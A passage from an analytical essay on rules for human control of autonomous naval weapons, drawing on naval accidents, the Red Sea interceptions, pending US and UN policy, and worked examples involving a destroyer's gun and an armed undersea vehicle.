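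The June 2026 memorandum also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revised directive shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators.

Some in Congress want firmer rules. A draft defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill does not specify what the human judgement should consist of, and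 it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it.

### The argument from the naval record

The failures at sea support an argument for a more demanding kind of rule. It has four premises.

1. Some failures of automated systems appear only in real use.
2. Some of them do grave harm before anyone corrects them.
3. A supervisor can prevent that harm only with enough time, information from a separate source, knowledge of the system's faults and the power to stop it.
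4. At sea, one or more of these conditions is often missing.

If the premises are true, a rule that only requires a person to be present will sometimes fail when it is needed. Rules should instead require the four conditions, or limit what the machine may do where a navy cannot provide them. This recommendation also assumes that the protection is worth the burden of providing it, which has to be judged for each requirement.

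### Whether newer AI removes the problem

A critic could object that the evidence for the claim about real use is old. The Vincennes's displays date from the 1980s, and newer software may make fewer mistakes. When Moore and colleagues tested mine classifiers at unseen sites, a large modern network did far better than a small early one. A critic could also argue that several failures resulted from too little training or testing. The Gettysburg's strike group trained together for two days instead of ten, and DOT&E spent years asking for a realistic torpedo.

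Better software and better tests would reduce the number of unexpected failures, but rare failures are harder to find. If a weapon picks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100 test engagements will not reveal the problem. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 engagements without a mistake, and a live-fire test may include only a handful. Simulations can run that many engagements, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate.

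The objection does change what a good rule looks like, because a human veto can make things worse when a system has proved more accurate than people in the conditions where a navy will use it. The rested sonar analysts in the fatigue study rejected more than a fifth of the software's correct cues. An operator who dismissed genuine missile warnings at a similar rate would expose the ship to missiles that the gun might have destroyed. A rule should therefore let a navy reduce human approval based on measured performance, but only for the waters, targets and equipment that the measurements cover.

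### The Red Sea interceptions

Known failures are a biased sample because investigators study accidents, not uneventful watches. The fighting in the Red Sea provides the best available evidence to correct for that bias. In March 2025 the White House said that the Houthis had attacked American warships 174 times since 2023, and none of those attacks had hit a ship. In October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles in about ten hours. The admiral in charge of the Navy's surface forces said in January 2025 that ships in the region had fired about 220 defensive missiles and 160 shells from their main guns.

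If every attack had the same independent chance of hitting, 174 attacks without a hit would put that chance below 1.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The crews' contribution is harder to estimate, because some weapons would have missed anyway and one attack could involve several weapons.

These interceptions are strong evidence that crews supervising automated defences can stop missiles and drones. Many of the engagements evidently left time for a decision, which also counts against the view that the conditions for good supervision are usually absent. The interceptions provide much less evidence about unwanted engagements, because the Navy does not publish how many friendly aircraft flew within range unharmed. During the same campaign, the Gettysburg fired on two American jets in one night, and the Hessen fired on an American drone.

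A few cases such as Flight 655 are enough to support the premise about grave harm, even if the failure rate is low. The rate matters when a navy decides what drawbacks to accept in a safeguard. A safeguard that slows every engagement might be worth having if the mistake it guards against happens in one battle in 20, but not if it happens in one in 10,000. Nobody outside the navies can say which rate is closer to the truth.

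### People as a source of error

Human error recurs in the naval accidents, so it is reasonable to ask why rules should put more trust in people. The Vincennes's crew reported that the airliner was diving while the ship's computers showed it climbing, the Yugiri's gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early, and the McCain's crew mistook a working rudder for a broken one.

This is a good objection to adding another person to approve each launch, but a poor one to the premise about supervisors, because most of these people lacked at least one of the four conditions. The captain of the Vincennes had little time, and nobody gave him a reading from another ship's radar. The McCain's helmsman did not know which station had the steering. The conditions make a good decision possible but do not guarantee it. The Yugiri's gunnery officer is the difficult case, since he could have radioed the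 pilot before firing but did not.

The premise is too strong in requiring all four conditions, because separate information and knowledge of faults can partly replace each other. An officer with a clear camera image of an aircraft has less need to know that the transponder equipment is unreliable. The students in the periscope experiment had no extra sensor, but they did far better when the software's tone indicated its uncertainty. Time and the power to stop the weapon are harder to replace, except with a device that stops it automatically, such as the one that limits how far a torpedo can turn.

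### Attacks that leave only seconds

The conditions were missing in different ways in each accident. The remote pilot on Lake Erie was not watching closely and had no horn to sound. The Gettysburg's new watch did not know that the identification system was failing, and the Stark had no one at its gun. The record supports nothing more precise than "often", because a list of accidents cannot yield a percentage.

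Rules that require human deliberation are hard to apply when there is too little time for it. In the last seconds before a missile hits, such a rule would leave the crew defenceless, which is Montgomery's objection to making Aegis wait for approval.

But a crew can exercise its judgement before the attack, as it does when it chooses the settings of the Phalanx. Automatic fire is therefore consistent with the argument, provided that the people who set its limits have the time and information they need to do so. This approach suits a short-range gun better than a long-range missile, and it does not help a crew that never expected an attack and left everything switched off.

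### Five requirements and their costs

Realistic testing addresses failures like that of the carriers' torpedo alarm, which the Navy tested in waters too empty to produce many false alarms. A realistic test would use an ordinary crew, normal traffic and faults that the testers introduce without warning. Such testing requires ship time and targets, and it delays deployment, which in wartime may leave sailors without a useful weapon. The ICRC and Gallego support thorough testing, while the Trump administration has prioritized speed. But skipping tests does not always save time, because sending the torpedo alarm to sea early delayed the full system.

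A fault display would have helped most on the Gettysburg. The software could regularly query aircraft that the crew knows to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter, and show how many reply. If 20 of the last 40 queries had gone unanswered, a new watch would see the problem at once. The engineering costs money, and operators may switch off a warning that appears too often, as one did with the Stark's audible alarm. The GGE on LAWS draft called for understandable displays and for measures against automation bias. Turkey accepted the UN text on the understanding that the text's references to control create no new legal standards. That reading would leave the choice of display to each navy.

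Limits on area, time, targets and number of attacks address the problem of crews using equipment outside the conditions it was designed for, as the US Army did when it ran the Patriot in a mode meant for heavy missile attacks. But an enemy can wait until the time limit expires or stay outside the permitted area. The 2025 draft included such limits, and the ICRC would also restrict targets to objects that are military objectives by nature. Russia opposes new restrictions of this kind.

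The evidence for rules on lost contact is thinner, because no case in the public naval record involves an armed craft that attacked after losing its link. Losses of unarmed craft show that contact will sometimes fail. Crews lost control of the Remote Minehunting System's vehicles four times in one trial, and Iran collected a Dive-LD. The first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from choosing new targets when communications failed. The UN draft called for timely deactivation or a mechanism for the weapon to destroy or disable itself. Such a rule lets an enemy disarm a weapon by jamming its radio. Turkey also wants to keep autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits a person has authorised beforehand.

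Incident reports would supply data missing from the accident record, provided navies also report hours of use. Crews could also learn from them about faults found on other ships, an opportunity the Gettysburg's crew may not have had. The Senate committee's bill would require reports to Congress on autonomous weapons. The UN draft covered only incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war, and a navy that mistakenly shoots down its own jet usually hasn't violated those laws. Navies can fairly object to publication because an enemy could use the reports to find weaknesses. Sending classified reports to an independent office would avoid most of that danger, but the office would need enough staff to read them.

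### A ship under missile attack

For example, a destroyer's crew might face enemy missiles while jets from their own carrier are returning from a strike. They could set the ship's last-ditch gun to automatic for two hours, but allow it to fire only at objects skimming the sea towards the ship at more than 450 knots. The jets would have orders to stay above 1,000 feet, and the ship's long-range missiles would still need the captain's approval.

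A contact that radar detects 12 nautical miles away, skimming the waves at 520 knots, will reach the ship in 83 seconds. That gives the captain time to approve launching a missile at it, and if the missile fails, the gun will fire automatically. Requiring a sailor to press the gun's button would delay the shot without adding any information.

A second contact is 20 nautical miles away at 2,000 feet, flying at 340 knots, about three and a half minutes from the ship. It sends no identification reply. Suppose that, with so many jets in the air, only one such contact in 50 is a missile. With the 99 per cent reply rate assumed earlier for friendly jets, silence on a working system raises the chance of a missile from 2 per cent to about 67 per cent. If a fault is losing half the replies, silence raises it only to about 4 per cent. On the earlier assumption that letting a missile through is ten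 times as bad as destroying a harmless aircraft, the captain should fire when the chance exceeds 9 per cent. The captain should therefore fire if the system is working, but hold fire if the fault display shows that half the replies are being lost.

The display would not always settle the matter. If half of all such contacts were missiles, a silent contact would still have a 66 per cent chance of being one, even with the fault, and the captain would still have reason to shoot. The warning would then mainly give the captain a reason to spend the next minute calling the carrier or the pilot, whose information does not depend on the broken equipment. If nobody answers, the captain has to decide without them and may be wrong. The limits on the gun also carry a risk, because it would ignore this contact even if it were a missile.

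Existing rules would permit nearly all of this. Department of Defense policy calls for clear feedback on a system's status, but the 2023 text does not specifically require the ship to measure its missing replies.

### An armed vehicle out of contact

A navy could send an AUV with one torpedo to patrol deep water and attack enemy submarines of a certain class. The vehicle would choose its own target within that class, so it would fit the UN definition. The ICRC's proposed restriction would allow it, because a submarine is a military objective by nature.

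Human approval may be feasible even when the vehicle can communicate only by sound. A two-kilobyte summary of a contact takes about three seconds to send, so an operator ten kilometres away could answer within half a minute, including the signal's travel time. But sending the message could reveal the vehicle's position. The operator would also see only what the vehicle's own classifier had reported, and could do little more than agree with it. Such approval would satisfy a rule requiring human presence without giving the operator the separate information needed to check the classifier.

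Limits on where the vehicle may attack would do more to prevent mistaken attacks. Suppose its classifier recognises 95 per cent of enemy submarines and mistakes 1 per cent of harmless contacts for them, and that a patrol meets one enemy submarine and 200 harmless vessels. About two-thirds of the contacts it labelled hostile would be harmless. If the vehicle ignored everything near the surface and met only five harmless contacts at depth, that share would fall to about 5 per cent. The navy would have to keep its own and allied submarines out of the area, as it did with the CAPTOR minefields. It would also need to test the classifier on vessels and waters outside the training data, because the 1 per cent figure might otherwise be badly wrong.

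A rule that disarmed an undersea vehicle carrying a torpedo whenever it lost contact would make the vehicle useless, because it is normally out of contact. Permission that expires would work better. The torpedo could stay armed for 12 hours, after which the vehicle would have to go to a set place for a new authorisation. If it didn't receive one, it would disarm the torpedo and head for a recovery point. At 3 knots, a vehicle with a navigation fault could stray 36 nautical miles in 12 hours, compared with 144 in 48 hours, so the shorter limit would reduce the area at risk to a sixteenth.

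The Hague rule for drifting mines allows only one hour. That limit would confine the vehicle to a radius of 3 nautical miles, too small for most patrols, so a navy would have to justify the longer period by showing that few other craft use the area. The visits also expose the vehicle, and an enemy who jams the signal can disable it permanently. A navy that could not keep other submarines away, or had never tested the classifier in those waters, could still send the vehicle without the torpedo and have it report its contacts to a crewed ship or aircraft.
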